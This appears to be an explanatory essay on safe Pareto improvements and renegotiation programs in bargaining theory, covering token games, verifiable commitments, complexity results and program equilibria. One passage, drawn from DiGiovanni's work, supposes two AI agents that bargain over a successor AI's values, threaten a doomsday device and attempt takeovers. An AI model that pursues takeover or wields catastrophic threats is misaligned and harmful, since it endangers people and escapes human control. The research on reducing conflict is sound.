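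In other cases, the assumptions are too weak to prove an obvious improvement. Suppose Aliceland could invade from the north or from the south, with the same results whenever Bobbesia has an army. Neither invasion dominates the other, so Aliceland has three armed actions left and only two unarmed ones to match them. The usual proof fails, even though the choice of route hardly seems important. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest adding an assumption that lets the principals treat duplicate actions as one, which would restore the SPI.

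### Improvements that one side can make alone

Both parliaments have to change their instructions in the Demand Game. Sometimes one principal can achieve an SPI alone, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call a unilateral SPI. Their examples involve two robots with different owners. Robot 2 manages a resource that both robots need, and it can control Robot 1's access tightly or let it use the resource freely. Robot 1 can steal as much as possible or use the resource as intended. In the simple Temptation Game, the payoffs are:

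| | Robot 2 controls access | Robot 2 gives free access |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 steals** | 1, 2 | 5, 1 |
| **Robot 1 refrains** | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

Stealing strictly dominates refraining for Robot 1. Robot 2 expects theft and therefore controls access, so Owner 1 gets 1 and Owner 2 gets 2. If Owner 1 publicly commits Robot 1 to refrain, Robot 2 does better by giving free access, and each owner gets 4. This is an SPI, but an ordinary commitment would produce it too. If Robot 1 moved first, it would refrain for the same reason.

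In the Complicated Temptation Game, each robot also has to choose a project. The robots work better on the same one, but Owner 1 does best if both choose Project 2 and Owner 2 does best if both choose Project 1.

| | Control, Project 1 | Control, Project 2 | Free access, Project 1 | Free access, Project 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Steal, Project 1** | 2, 4 | 1, 1 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| **Steal, Project 2** | 1, 1 | 4, 2 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
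| **Refrain, Project 1** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 5 | 3, 2 |
| **Refrain, Project 2** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 5, 3 |

As before, stealing strictly dominates refraining, and once refraining is eliminated, controlling access strictly dominates giving it freely. By default, the robots end up in the top left quarter of the table, where they have a coordination problem with no obvious solution. If Owner 1 rules out stealing, Robot 2 has no reason to control access, and the robots move to the bottom right quarter.

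Every outcome there is better for both owners than the outcome in the matching position at the top left. But if Robot 1 uses the true payoffs, it may choose a different project than it would have by default. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that Robot 2 will choose Project 1. In the original game, Robot 1 expects 1.7 from Project 1 and 1.9 from Project 2, so it chooses Project 2. In the new game, it expects 3 from Project 1 and 2.9 from Project 2, so it chooses Project 1. If Robot 2 chooses Project 2 in both games, Owner 1 gets 3 in the new game instead of 4 in the original.

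To prevent this, Owner 1 also tells Robot 1 to value the four outcomes at the bottom right at 2, 1, 1 and 4, as it would have valued the matching ones at the top left. Owner 2's payoffs need no adjustment, because each is 1 higher than its match at the top left, and adding the same amount to all of a player's payoffs doesn't affect their choices. The two quarters of the table are now isomorphic, and each outcome at the top left corresponds to a better one at the bottom right.

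| Projects chosen by Robot 1 and Robot 2 | Payoffs by default | Payoffs after Owner 1's change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| 2 and 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| 2 and 2 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |

Owner 2 doesn't have to sign anything or change Robot 2's goals. Owner 2 could even choose in person, without a robot, after seeing what Owner 1 has told Robot 1 to do.

One objection is that an owner who can commit alone doesn't need to protect the other owner's payoff. Owner 1 could commit Robot 1 to refrain and work on Project 2. Owner 2's best reply would then be to give free access and also work on Project 2, which would get Owner 1 the payoff of 5 it wants. But Owner 2 would get only 3, when it might have got 4 by default.

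Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that this kind of commitment is the better choice in many situations, but they doubt that the other side will always give its best reply to a commitment that treats it unfairly. Owner 2 may have already promised to retaliate against such commitments, or may want a reputation for resisting them. Anger and a sense of fairness in effect commit many people to retaliating. In ultimatum games, standard theory predicts that the responder will accept even a tiny share, but in experiments people often end up with an equal split. A reputation for retaliating against an SPI would be much less useful, since it would discourage others from offering changes that can only help.

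The strength of this argument depends on how likely retaliation is. If Owner 2 punishes the commitment by having Robot 2 control access, both owners get 0. Suppose Owner 1 expects that both robots would otherwise have chosen Project 1, so that the SPI is worth 3 to Owner 1. Committing to Project 2 is then better unless the chance of retaliation is above 40%. If Owner 1 instead expects that both robots would have chosen Project 2, the SPI is worth 5, and even a small risk of retaliation is a reason to prefer the SPI. So an owner who expects to do badly in bargaining is most tempted to impose a solution. Owner 2 can reduce the temptation by making its willingness to retaliate known beforehand.

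### Instructions that depend on each other

In the Demand Game, disarming alone would be disastrous for either parliament. If Aliceland told its commission to go without an army whatever Bobbesia did, Bobbesia could keep its own army and get 5, leaving Aliceland with −5. Each parliament's instructions must therefore apply only if the other has given matching ones.

Oesterheld and Conitzer show how this could work in a program game. Unlike the programs that cooperate with copies of themselves in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the parliaments' programs can hand the decision to a representative with a command such as "play this game as well as you can". The parliament doesn't have to understand how its representative will choose. In the desert dispute, both parliaments could submit this program: if the other program is the same as this one, let the commission play the unarmed game in which a clash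 counts as −3; otherwise, send the army and demand the desert.

Neither parliament can gain by submitting a different program. If Bobbesia does, it faces an armed demand and can get at most 0, by arming itself and refraining. If it submits the same program as Aliceland, it gets 0, 1 or 2, depending on what the commissions do. The two programs are therefore in equilibrium, even though neither parliament can say how the desert will be divided.

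The general theorem is that any SPI can be the result of a program equilibrium if the default gives each player at least its minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the others could hold it down to. Tennenholtz's theorem also requires that each player get at least this much. The condition is needed because threats keep players from submitting other programs, and no threat can push a player below its minimax payoff. A player who would get less than that by following the agreement would leave. An SPI gives each player at least as much as the default, so if the default is good enough to keep everyone in, the SPI is too.

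In the Demand Game, where the minimax payoff is 0, commissions would meet the condition if they played the randomised equilibrium, but not if they were certain to go to war, because they would then get −3. The program above would still be an equilibrium in that case, because no outcome of the unarmed game gives either country less than 0. The condition guarantees an equilibrium but isn't always necessary for one.

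The theorem also doesn't show that the parliaments would adopt the SPI. They could submit matching programs that let their commissions play the original game but that punish any other program with an armed demand. That would also be an equilibrium if the default meets the condition. If one parliament submitted such a program and the other submitted one that adopts the SPI, the mismatch would again lead to war.

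A jointly signed contract would avoid that danger. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention contracts that take effect only once every player has signed. If either parliament refused to sign, the commissions would play the original game. The principals could use ordinary contracts with human representatives, in which each representative's pay depends on the terms of the other side's contract. They could also use smart contracts, which are programs that run on a public blockchain where anyone can check them.

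The altered payoffs in an SPI have a different purpose from those in some earlier proposals. Amartya Sen, and later Werner Raub, considered players in a Prisoner's Dilemma who change their own preferences so that they want to cooperate if and only if the other player does. If both change, mutual cooperation becomes the only efficient equilibrium. If only one does, both still defect, so a player can safely change its preferences without a separate agreement. The new preferences are themselves the conditional commitment, whereas in the Demand Game the matching programs or the joint contract provide the commitment, and the new payoffs are meant to keep each commission as cautious about demanding the desert as it was when a clash meant war.

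If a parliament refuses to sign a joint contract, it gets the default. A parliament that accepts the assumptions has no reason to prefer the default to an SPI, but it might still refuse to sign if it thought holding out would get it an SPI it liked better.

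## What must be enforceable, and how hard an improvement is to find, 2022 to 2026

The parliaments' safe Pareto improvement (SPI) needed a harmless kind of clash and commissions that would credibly treat it as war. Many disputes have no harmless kind of clash, and few negotiators can prove which outcomes they fear. Some variants of the idea drop one of these requirements, but they require different promises, and some are much easier to find than others.

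### Bargaining with tokens

If the parties have no harmless way to clash, they can invent one, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call a token game. The representatives choose between meaningless moves that stand for the original ones, and a rule the principals fixed beforehand maps the result to an outcome of the real dispute.

Suppose the countries in the Demand Game can take only their armed actions. Each country's commission writes "demand" or "refrain" on a card, and its parliament pays it as if the countries had taken the actions written on the cards.

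| What Alice and Bob write | Payoffs in their instructions | What the countries then do | True payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, demand | −3, −3 | Both hold back | 1, 1 |
| Demand, refrain | 2, 0 | Aliceland takes the desert | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, demand | 0, 2 | Bobbesia takes the desert | 0, 2 |
| Refrain, refrain | 1, 1 | Both hold back | 1, 1 |

The payoffs in the instructions are the same as in the original game, so by the isomorphism assumption each commission will write "demand" exactly when it would have sent the army. The rule changes only the result of a clash and has to leave the other three results alone, because any change to them would hurt one of the countries. A coin toss for the desert could also settle a clash, and would be worth 1 to each country on average.

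This version requires more of the parties than the unarmed one. It adds a second stage, in which the commissions see each other's cards and must carry out the result. If the rule uses a lottery, both sides must act on the same random draw. The payoffs must also not change just because the parties have coordinated.

The last requirement can fail in the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. As Oesterheld and Conitzer point out, people admire the winner for accepting a grave risk. Drivers who let cards decide who swerves would not earn that admiration. A government that wanted the desert mainly to show its resolve would have the same problem.

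### What it costs to insist on safety

Principals who are willing to bet on their beliefs can sometimes do better than any SPI. In an example from Oesterheld and Conitzer, two players might end up with payoffs of 4 and 0 or of 0 and 4, but they could instead agree to take 3 each. If the first two outcomes are equally likely and are the only possible defaults, each player expects 2 without the agreement and gains 1 from making it.

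No SPI can match it. An SPI must still give at least 4 to a player who would have got 4, and no feasible outcome that does so gives the other player more than 0. Requiring safety therefore leaves each player 1 worse off.

But both players will accept the agreement only if neither is too confident of winning. A player who puts their chance of winning above 75% values the default at more than 3 and will refuse. If both put their own chance at 80%, both refuse, even though they can't both be right. An SPI gives up some of the possible gain so that consent doesn't depend on such estimates.

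For two players, a graph can show the limits of safety, with one player's payoff on each axis and a point for every outcome that the representatives might reach by default. A token game can move each point up, to the right, or both, but never down or to the left, and it can't move a point that is already efficient. The players' expected payoffs are the average of the resulting points, weighted by how likely each one is.

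Oesterheld and Conitzer use this to identify improvements that always have a safe equivalent. They take the default outcomes that are best and worst for the first player, raise the second player's payoff in each as far as possible while holding the first player's fixed, and join the two resulting points with a straight line. They then draw a second line with the roles reversed. Any improvement on the default average that lies below both lines can be achieved safely. The condition is looser if a single feasible outcome is at least as good for both players as every default outcome, since the rule can then replace every default outcome with that one.

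In the Demand Game, safety costs nothing in total, but it limits how the countries can share the gain. Suppose the commissions would play the randomised equilibrium, which is worth 0.75 to each country. A lottery that gave Aliceland the desert 60% of the time would be worth 1.2 to Aliceland and 0.8 to Bobbesia, so both would gain. An SPI must leave the peaceful outcomes alone, and these already contribute about 0.94 to each country's average. It can redistribute only what replaces the war, which has a probability of 1/16, so Aliceland can't expect more than about 1.06. (Oesterheld and Conitzer state that every improvement in this game has a safe equivalent. By this calculation, that is true of the total but not of every division.)

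### Promises that an outsider can check

Even with tokens, a party must still convince the other side that its commission strongly wants to avoid a harmless clash. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld look for SPIs that avoid this problem by using only ex post verifiable commitments, which are promises about behaviour that others can check by watching what happens in the game. Courts can enforce such promises, and breaking them can damage a player's reputation. The players can also keep their own goals and bargain in person.

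The simplest such promise is to give up certain actions, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld call disarmament. In their example, Alice is a contract lawyer negotiating with Bob. Each can make low, medium or high demands. Alice can also hide loopholes in the fine print, and Bob can insist on a simple contract, which limits the damage from loopholes but is less flexible. By default, Alice always includes loopholes, so Bob always insists on a simple contract.

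If Alice can credibly promise to leave out the loopholes, perhaps by telling all their friends, Bob no longer needs a simple contract. With a flexible contract and no loopholes, each gets exactly 1 more than before for every combination of demands. Two medium demands pay 5 each instead of 4, and a failed negotiation pays 2 each instead of 1. The new game is therefore isomorphic to the old one, and the promise is an SPI. (In the published numbers, Bob is indifferent between the two types of contract once the loopholes are gone, so he needs some slight reason to prefer the flexible one.)

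Disarmament is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) if it leaves the players with a game that matches the original but has payoffs at least as high in every outcome and higher in some. It is also an SPI if every remaining outcome is at least as good for everyone as every default outcome, and at least one default outcome is worse for someone than all the remaining ones. Neither condition can be met in the Demand Game, where banning armies alone isn't safe.

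### Tokens without altered goals

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also study token games in which each combination of tokens leads to a real outcome or lottery. The players value each combination at exactly what that outcome or lottery is worth to them, so nobody has to pretend that a clash is worse than it is.

In the example, two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has opened between them. Each can claim the whole seaway or only the disputed part, and can send its navy or just announce the claim. If only one country claims the whole seaway, it provokes international outrage, so by default both claim only the disputed part. The table shows what each country gets by default and in a token game that replaces the dispute.

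| Choices of the two countries | Default payoffs | Token game payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Navy, announcement | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Announcement, navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both send navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

The loser can get 2 instead of 0 because the countries can do better if both claim the whole seaway. If one then sends its navy and the other makes an announcement, the one that sends its navy gets 8 and the other gets −1. The winner of the token game sends its navy with probability 2/3 and makes the announcement with probability 1/3, so the winner averages 5 and the loser averages 2. If both play the navy token, a coin toss decides whether they make peaceful announcements about the disputed part or fight over it.

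Every payoff in the token game is 0.6 times the default payoff plus 2. The two games are therefore isomorphic, and each country should choose the token that stands for what it would have done anyway. No fixed deal could have satisfied two countries that each expected to win 5, because they can get at most 7 between them.

An observer can check that everyone keeps these promises. The countries write down their tokens in private and reveal them together, or use cryptography to do the same remotely. For the lottery, each country can submit a string of random bits, and a fixed formula combines the strings into a result that neither side controls. The observer then only has to compare the countries' actions with the outcome the rule prescribes.

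Whoever enforces the agreement must also hold the countries to its bad outcomes. After a clash of tokens, the countries may have to fight a war, depending on the coin, even though both would rather cancel it. If they expected to cancel it and make announcements instead, a clash would always give each a payoff of 2. Backing down against the navy token also gives a payoff of 2, so neither country would have a reason to back down, and the token game would no longer match the original dispute. The same problem made it hard for players in repeated games to threaten permanent mutual defection. It is hard to imagine a court enforcing a promise to start a war, though it might enforce a promise to share a seaway.

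Token games of this type also fail in the Demand Game. To keep the game isomorphic, the rule must replace each of Aliceland's payoffs *v* with *mv* + *b*, using the same positive *m* and the same *b* throughout. Aliceland's payoff of 2 can't fall, because that would hurt Aliceland, and it can't rise, because the outcome is efficient and a rise would hurt Bobbesia. The same is true of its payoff of 0 when Bobbesia wins. So 2*m* + *b* = 2 and *b* = 0, which gives *m* = 1, and Aliceland's payoff from war is still −3.

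For two players, this argument rules out an SPI whenever two default outcomes with different payoffs are efficient. If no default outcome is efficient, an SPI always exists. If exactly one is, an SPI exists when that outcome gives each player either their best or their worst default payoff, but not when it lies strictly between the two for both players. If it is at an extreme for only one player, existence depends on whether the remaining outcomes leave room to raise that player's payoff. These results allow lotteries. In the extended version, Sauerberg and Oesterheld note that tokens that stand for single outcomes guarantee the players their exact payoffs instead of an average, but make fewer SPIs possible.

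### Promises that depend on what a player would have done

The remaining type of commitment, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld call default remapping, does work in the Demand Game. If both countries can credibly reveal what they would have done by default, they can promise that both will hold back if both would have sent their armies to demand the desert, and that otherwise they will follow their defaults.

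If every player can take part, a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) exists whenever at least one outcome that survives the elimination of strictly dominated actions is inefficient. The proof doesn't need the assumption about isomorphic games, because the promise refers directly to the default. This approach allows the same SPIs as the token games with altered goals. DiGiovanni and colleagues use a similar idea in programs that renegotiate.

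Sometimes remapping one player's default is enough. In the Complicated Temptation Game, Owner 1 gave Robot 1 new goals, which persuaded Robot 2 to give free access to the resource. With default remapping, Owner 1 instead promises that Robot 1 will not steal and will work on whichever project it would have chosen if it were stealing. Robot 2 then has no reason to control access, and its choice between projects is the same as before.

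Proving what one would have done is difficult. Sauerberg and Oesterheld admit that this is a strong thing to assume players can do, but suggest cases in which they could. A player might be known to copy a public figure's strategy or to follow the advice of a forthcoming paper. Others can then check the promise when the advice appears. An AI system might provide similar evidence if others could run a copy of it on the original game. But a parliament that asks its commission afterwards what the commission would have done has no such evidence, and a commission that knows a clash will be harmless has an incentive to say it would have demanded the desert.

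| Arrangement | What others must be able to verify | Does it help in the Demand Game? |
|---|---|---|
| New goals for representatives, with or without tokens | What the representatives are trying to achieve | Yes |
| Giving up actions | That nobody takes them | No |
| Tokens valued at their true payoffs | The tokens, the lottery and the final actions | No |
| Remapping both defaults | What each side would have done | Yes |

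The promises that an ordinary court could check most easily don't help in the desert example. An outright win for either side is already efficient there, so a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) has to remove the war without changing anything else. The parties then need some other reason to behave as if war were still possible.

### How hard it is to find an improvement

Even if the parties could enforce an SPI, they might not be able to find one. Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how quickly the number of steps needed to solve it grows with its size, which here is the size of the payoff table. If a problem is solvable in polynomial time, the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of that size. For NP-complete problems, it is easy to check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every large case.

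In the table below, the first two results come from Oesterheld and Conitzer and the others from Sauerberg and Oesterheld.

| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Find new goals and actions for the representatives | NP-complete |
| Do the same with tokens and lotteries | Polynomial time |
| Check whether giving up particular actions is an SPI | Equivalent to graph isomorphism |
| Find actions to give up | NP-complete |
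| Find a token game with true payoffs and lotteries | Polynomial time |
| Do the same without lotteries | Polynomial time for any fixed number of players |
| Find a way to remap one player's default | NP-hard (at least as hard as NP-complete) |
| Find a way to remap everyone's default | Polynomial time |

To find new goals without using tokens, one first removes the strictly dominated actions, which is quick. One then fits the remaining smaller table into the full table so that every outcome lands on one that is at least as good for every player. This second step resembles subgraph isomorphism, the NP-complete problem of finding a small network inside a larger one. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove the connection by turning networks into payoff tables, so a fast general method for finding SPIs could also be used to find one network inside another quickly. Finding an SPI remains NP-complete with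 only two players, and even if only one of them can change a representative's instructions.

Checking a particular disarmament is somewhat easier. It requires determining whether two given tables match after relabelling, which is equivalent to the graph isomorphism problem of deciding whether two networks have the same structure. Experts commonly believe this problem is harder than those solvable in polynomial time but easier than NP-complete ones.

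With tokens and altered goals, the parties can check separately, for each possible default outcome, whether some lottery over real outcomes would be at least as good for everyone and better for someone. They can do this quickly with linear programming, a standard optimisation method.

NP-completeness matters little in small disputes. If the players have *m* actions in total and *l* of them survive elimination, the search for new goals takes on the order of *m*^*l* steps, because each surviving action can be assigned to at most *m* actions. In the full Demand Game, *m* is 8 and *l* is 4, so the bound is 4,096. Only 144 assignments are actually possible, because each country can assign its two armed actions to two of its four actions in 12 ways.

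The number of surviving actions matters much more than the initial number. If the players had 100 actions between them, the bound would be 100 million with 4 survivors, which a computer can manage, and 10^40 with 20, which is far too many for a simple search. But these are worst cases, and many large games may have structure that makes an SPI easy to spot. Only one party needs to find it, since the others can check the proposal quickly if they are shown which outcomes correspond.

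Even the polynomial-time results assume that somebody can write down the payoff table. Thirty players with two actions each already produce more than a billion outcomes, and a negotiation with many rounds can have far more. Some of these games have shorter descriptions, but the problem may then become harder relative to the length of the description. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that finding a token game without lotteries becomes NP-hard if the description lists only the nonzero payoffs. In most real negotiations, the parties would first have to reduce the dispute to a few options, and an SPI for the simplified game might not be safe in the real one.

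### Comparing games that are already on the table

Sometimes the parties already have a list of possible games, so they don't have to search and only need to know whether one game is a safe improvement on another. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* studies this problem. It treats each assumption about how two games correspond as a constraint that allows some combinations of outcomes and rules out others. One game is a safe improvement on another if its outcome is better in every combination of outcomes, across all the games, that satisfies every constraint.

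For example, suppose removing a strictly dominated action turns game A into game B, and doubling every payoff in B and then adding 4 gives game C. If B has the payoffs of the armed Demand Game, which are −3, 0, 1 and 2, then the corresponding payoffs in C are −2, 4, 6 and 8. Players should treat A like B and B like C, so both do better in C, whatever would have happened in A.

If the constraints can be of any kind, deciding whether an improvement is safe is co-NP-complete. A single counterexample can quickly show that an improvement is not safe, but nobody knows a fast general method of proving that no counterexample exists. This holds even for small games, so the difficulty comes from the constraints. For instance, people might have many overlapping beliefs about which focal point in one game corresponds to which in another, and chaining these beliefs two at a time can miss conclusions that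 follow from all of them together.

The usual assumptions avoid this problem because they are max-closed. Constraints are max-closed if the outcomes within each game can be ranked so that, whenever a constraint allows two pairs of outcomes, it also allows the pair of the higher-ranked outcomes from each game. In that case, simple steps such as going from A to B and then from B to C will find, in polynomial time, every safe improvement that follows from the constraints. The assumptions about dominated actions and isomorphic games are max-closed. So is the assumption that players reach a Nash equilibrium without randomising in games that have such an equilibrium, although Oesterheld and Conitzer find it questionable when there are several equilibria.

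This is consistent with the earlier result that finding new goals for representatives is NP-complete. The fast method needs a list of candidate games and takes longer as the list grows, but principals who can give their representatives any goals have infinitely many games to choose from. *Choosing What Game to Play* also proves that if an infinite collection of games and constraints implies a safe improvement, some finite part of the collection already does. A short argument may therefore be enough to convince every party that a proposed game is safe, even if the game was hard to find.

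## Programs that renegotiate after bargaining fails, 2024 to 2026

Even if every party can see that a change is safe, each still has to choose it. Oesterheld and Conitzer's parliaments had no probabilities to guide that choice, but most negotiators have some idea, possibly wrong, of what the other side will do. In a paper first released in March 2024, DiGiovanni and colleagues asked whether players like this would each decide, without consulting the other, to submit a program that reopens a failed negotiation with the opponent. The result changes only if both sides have agreed to the same alternative, whereas the owner could rewrite the art dealer's contract without the buyer's knowledge.

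### Best replies to mistaken beliefs

In this model, each player assigns probabilities to the programs the others might submit. A subjective equilibrium is a set of programs and beliefs in which each player's program has the highest expected payoff given that player's beliefs. DiGiovanni and colleagues take the concept from Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. In a Nash equilibrium, each choice must also be a best reply to what the others actually do. The two governments that went to war because each put the chance of a rival demand at 10% were in a subjective equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium.

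In the paper's main example, the Scheduling Game, two AI assistants disagree over a meeting time. Their principals meet only if the assistants choose the same slot.

| | Player 2: Slot 1 | Player 2: Slot 2 | Player 2: Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: Slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: Slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 2 might sensibly submit an accommodating program that chooses Slot 1 if the other program is exactly "always Slot 1", and Slot 2 otherwise. It gets 3 against a program that would give way, and 1 instead of 0 against one that never would.

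Suppose player 1 thinks player 2 is equally likely to submit this accommodating program or "always Slot 2". If player 1 submits "always Slot 1", it expects 1.5. Any other program gets at most 1, because both of player 2's possible programs would respond with Slot 2. "Always Slot 1" is therefore player 1's best choice, as it is whenever player 1 puts the chance of the accommodating program above one third. If player 2 has the mirror image of these beliefs, it submits "always Slot 2". The assistants then choose different slots and both principals get 0, although each program was the best choice given its owner's beliefs.

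DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players would be willing to renegotiate under any beliefs that meet one condition. Showing only that renegotiation occurs in some subjective equilibrium would prove little. Subjective equilibrium is a weak requirement, since odd enough beliefs can justify very odd programs. Their result also covers more cases than a result about Nash equilibria would, because it includes players who have badly misjudged each other. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) starts from the same kind of model and relaxes several of its assumptions. It doesn't imply that AI systems will play a Nash equilibrium either.

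### How a renegotiation program works

A renegotiation program consists of a default program, which is whatever the player would otherwise have submitted, and a renegotiation function, which maps every outcome of the game to one that is at least as good for every player. The function can leave most outcomes unchanged, but it must improve at least one of them for at least one player.

With two players, the program goes through these steps:

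1. It reads the other program and checks whether that is a renegotiation program too. If not, it lets its own default program respond, and stops.
2. It works out what the two default programs would do against each other. This is the default outcome.
3. It applies both players' renegotiation functions to the default outcome and compares the results.
4. If the results are the same, it plays its part in the improved outcome.
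5. If they differ, it plays its part in the default outcome.

With more players, all of them must have submitted renegotiation programs, and all the proposed improvements must match.

Howard's warning about programs that simulate each other forever doesn't apply to the second step, because each program runs only the two defaults, which are not renegotiation programs themselves. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that the defaults always finish, as is standard in work on program games.

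In the Scheduling Game, suppose the players keep "always Slot 1" and "always Slot 2" as their defaults, and both use a renegotiation function that replaces any failure to meet with a meeting at Slot 3. Each program detects that the other also renegotiates and that their defaults would choose different slots. Both functions return Slot 3, so the players meet there and each gets 1 instead of 0. If one default had been the accommodating program, the defaults would have agreed on a slot and the functions would not have changed it.

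The proposals must match exactly. If player 2's function replaced a failed meeting with Slot 2, the programs would fall back on their defaults and the principals wouldn't meet. The players can therefore disagree about which improvement to take, much as they disagreed about the slot.

DiGiovanni gives an example with much higher stakes. Agents A and B are negotiating over what values to give a successor AI, and each will try to take over if they can't agree. A's default program demands a 50% share of the successor's values no matter what. B's default program demands 80% and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so B triggers the device.

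Now suppose both agents add the same proposal to their programs, which is to attempt a takeover without doomsday devices if their demands clash. Each program identifies the other, calculates that the defaults would end in doomsday, and confirms that the proposals match. The agents then fight for control without the devices, and one of them may still lose everything. But they avoid doomsday without either agent lowering its demand or accepting the other's idea of a fair share.

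Against an opponent that doesn't renegotiate, both agents keep their original demands, 50% for A and 80% for B. B also still triggers the device if the opponent refuses.

### Honouring a war that nobody fights

The two agents could do better than a less destructive fight by agreeing to what DiGiovanni calls simulated conflict. They bargain as they would have anyway, but if bargaining fails, they honour the outcome of a simulated war instead of waging a real one. A lottery with the same odds as the war has the same effect on average.

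*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024) explains the theory to a wider audience. Its example is a territory worth 100 that two countries can divide in any way. If they can't agree, they fight a war that costs each country 50. Suppose one country, Aliceland, would win the whole territory with probability 60%.

| If bargaining fails | Aliceland expects | Bobbesia expects |
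|---|---|---|
| Real war | 60 − 50 = 10 | 40 − 50 = −10 |
| Lottery with the same odds | 60 | 40 |

Each country is better off by exactly the damage the war would have done to it. Aliceland keeps the advantage of its stronger army, which it would have lost under an even split.

Macé and colleagues point out that this assumes both countries know the odds. One country may accept only a lottery that reflects its chance of winning, while the other insists on a coin toss. In the example, each country would much prefer either lottery to war. But if Aliceland's program proposes 60% and Bobbesia's proposes 50%, the proposals don't match and the countries fight. With a simulation, the countries don't need to agree on a number, but they must agree on how to simulate the war.

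DiGiovanni mentions two historical precedents, while noting that they differ from the AI case in important ways. One is single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies. The other is counting coup, a practice among Native American peoples of the Great Plains in which a warrior won honour by touching an enemy and getting away. An obvious difference is that an army whose champion has lost can still attack. In the program game, the programs carry out the result themselves, so the loser cannot back out. Real parties to a simulated war would need some other way to bind the loser, who would still have all its weapons.

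### Safe afterwards and worth choosing beforehand

DiGiovanni and colleagues make two claims about renegotiation, Propositions 1 and 2. Only Proposition 2 is about whether players would choose renegotiation.

Proposition 1 applies to any set of programs the players might have submitted. If each player turns its program into a renegotiation program, with the original as the default, and all of them use the same renegotiation function, the change is a safe Pareto improvement. Because the players share a function, their proposals always match, so the result is whatever the function assigns to the default outcome. By definition, that result is no worse for any player than the default outcome.

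This ex post claim compares the outcome when everyone renegotiates in the same way with the outcome when nobody does. A player deciding alone can't assume that the others will renegotiate or that they will propose the same improvement.

Proposition 2 is the ex ante claim. Suppose each player has chosen a program that is best given its beliefs, and at least one of these programs doesn't renegotiate. Any player whose program doesn't renegotiate can make it the default of a renegotiation program without lowering its own expected payoff. The beliefs stay the same, and the new programs still form a subjective equilibrium. The player can use any renegotiation function, because the function has no effect unless the other side has proposed the same improvement.

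The proof considers each opponent that the player thinks possible.

- **The opponent doesn't renegotiate.** The new program lets its default respond, so it acts exactly as the old one would have. If the opponent also treats the two programs alike, the payoff is the same.
- **The opponent renegotiates but proposes something else.** Both programs fall back on the default outcome. The old program would have led to the same outcome, provided that it treats a renegotiation program just as it treats that program's default.
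- **The opponent proposes the same improvement.** The players get the improved outcome, which is at least as good for both as the default.

The table shows what this means for player 1 in the Scheduling Game if its default is "always Slot 1" and it proposes Slot 3 when the players fail to meet.

| What player 2 submits | Player 1's payoff without renegotiation | With renegotiation |
|---|---|---|
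| "Always Slot 2", without renegotiation | 0 | 0 |
| "Always Slot 2", proposing Slot 2 after a failure | 0 | 0 |
| "Always Slot 2", proposing Slot 3 after a failure | 0 | 1 |
| A program that gives way to stubborn opponents, whether or not they renegotiate | 3 | 3 |

Since no number in the last column is lower than the one beside it, player 1 doesn't need to know how likely each row is. This is a large advantage over a fixed compromise. A player who is 90% sure of getting Slot 1 would refuse to settle for Slot 3 in advance, because that would trade an expected payoff of 2.7 for a payoff of 1. The same player loses nothing by proposing Slot 3 as a fallback, because the fallback applies only if the player turns out to be wrong.

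Renegotiation might also tempt players to choose more aggressive defaults, as the arbitrator in the Demand Game did. Proposition 2 doesn't address this, because it compares a program with a version of itself that has the same default.

### When a player is indifferent

Proposition 2 shows that renegotiating is no worse, but this doesn't show that players will do it. If player 1 is certain that player 2 will submit a program from one of the rows where the payoffs are equal, player 1 has no reason to prefer either version. If both players think this way, both may leave out renegotiation and miss a meeting they could have had.

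DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore add a tie-breaking preference. When two programs have the same expected payoff and only one renegotiates, the player picks that one. They find this plausible because, all else equal, players should like having more opportunities to coordinate.

The tie-breaking preference is reasonable if renegotiation is free. But if player 1 thinks there is a 1% chance that player 2 will propose Slot 3 after a failure, proposing it raises player 1's expected payoff by only 0.01. A small loss from writing the extra instructions, or from letting the other side inspect them, would outweigh that gain. When a failed negotiation means war, even a 1% chance of avoiding it may be worth a lot, so the preference matters less where renegotiation would help most.

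### Beating every alternative, or only the default

This approach also helps with what Oesterheld has called a gap in the justification for SPIs. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's earlier framework, an SPI is certain to be at least as good as letting the representatives play the original game. But as DiGiovanni explains, it may be worse than another instruction the principals could give. For example, a parliament might accept that having its commission play the unarmed game is better than having it play the armed game, but still want to order its army into the desert whatever the commission thinks.

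A renegotiation program can use any program as its default. If a parliament thinks an unconditional order to demand the desert is its best option, it can make that order the default and add an offer to replace a war with something less destructive. Proposition 2 then applies to the order as it would to any other program. The parliament doesn't have to accept anyone else's view of what would have happened without renegotiation.

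### Opponents who react to the willingness to renegotiate

Two of the three cases in the proof depend on DiGiovanni and colleagues' assumption that renegotiation won't be punished. Each player must be certain that if its program and an opponent's don't end up renegotiating, the opponent's program will respond exactly as it would have responded to the player's default. The player's own default must also treat a renegotiation program as it would treat that program's default.

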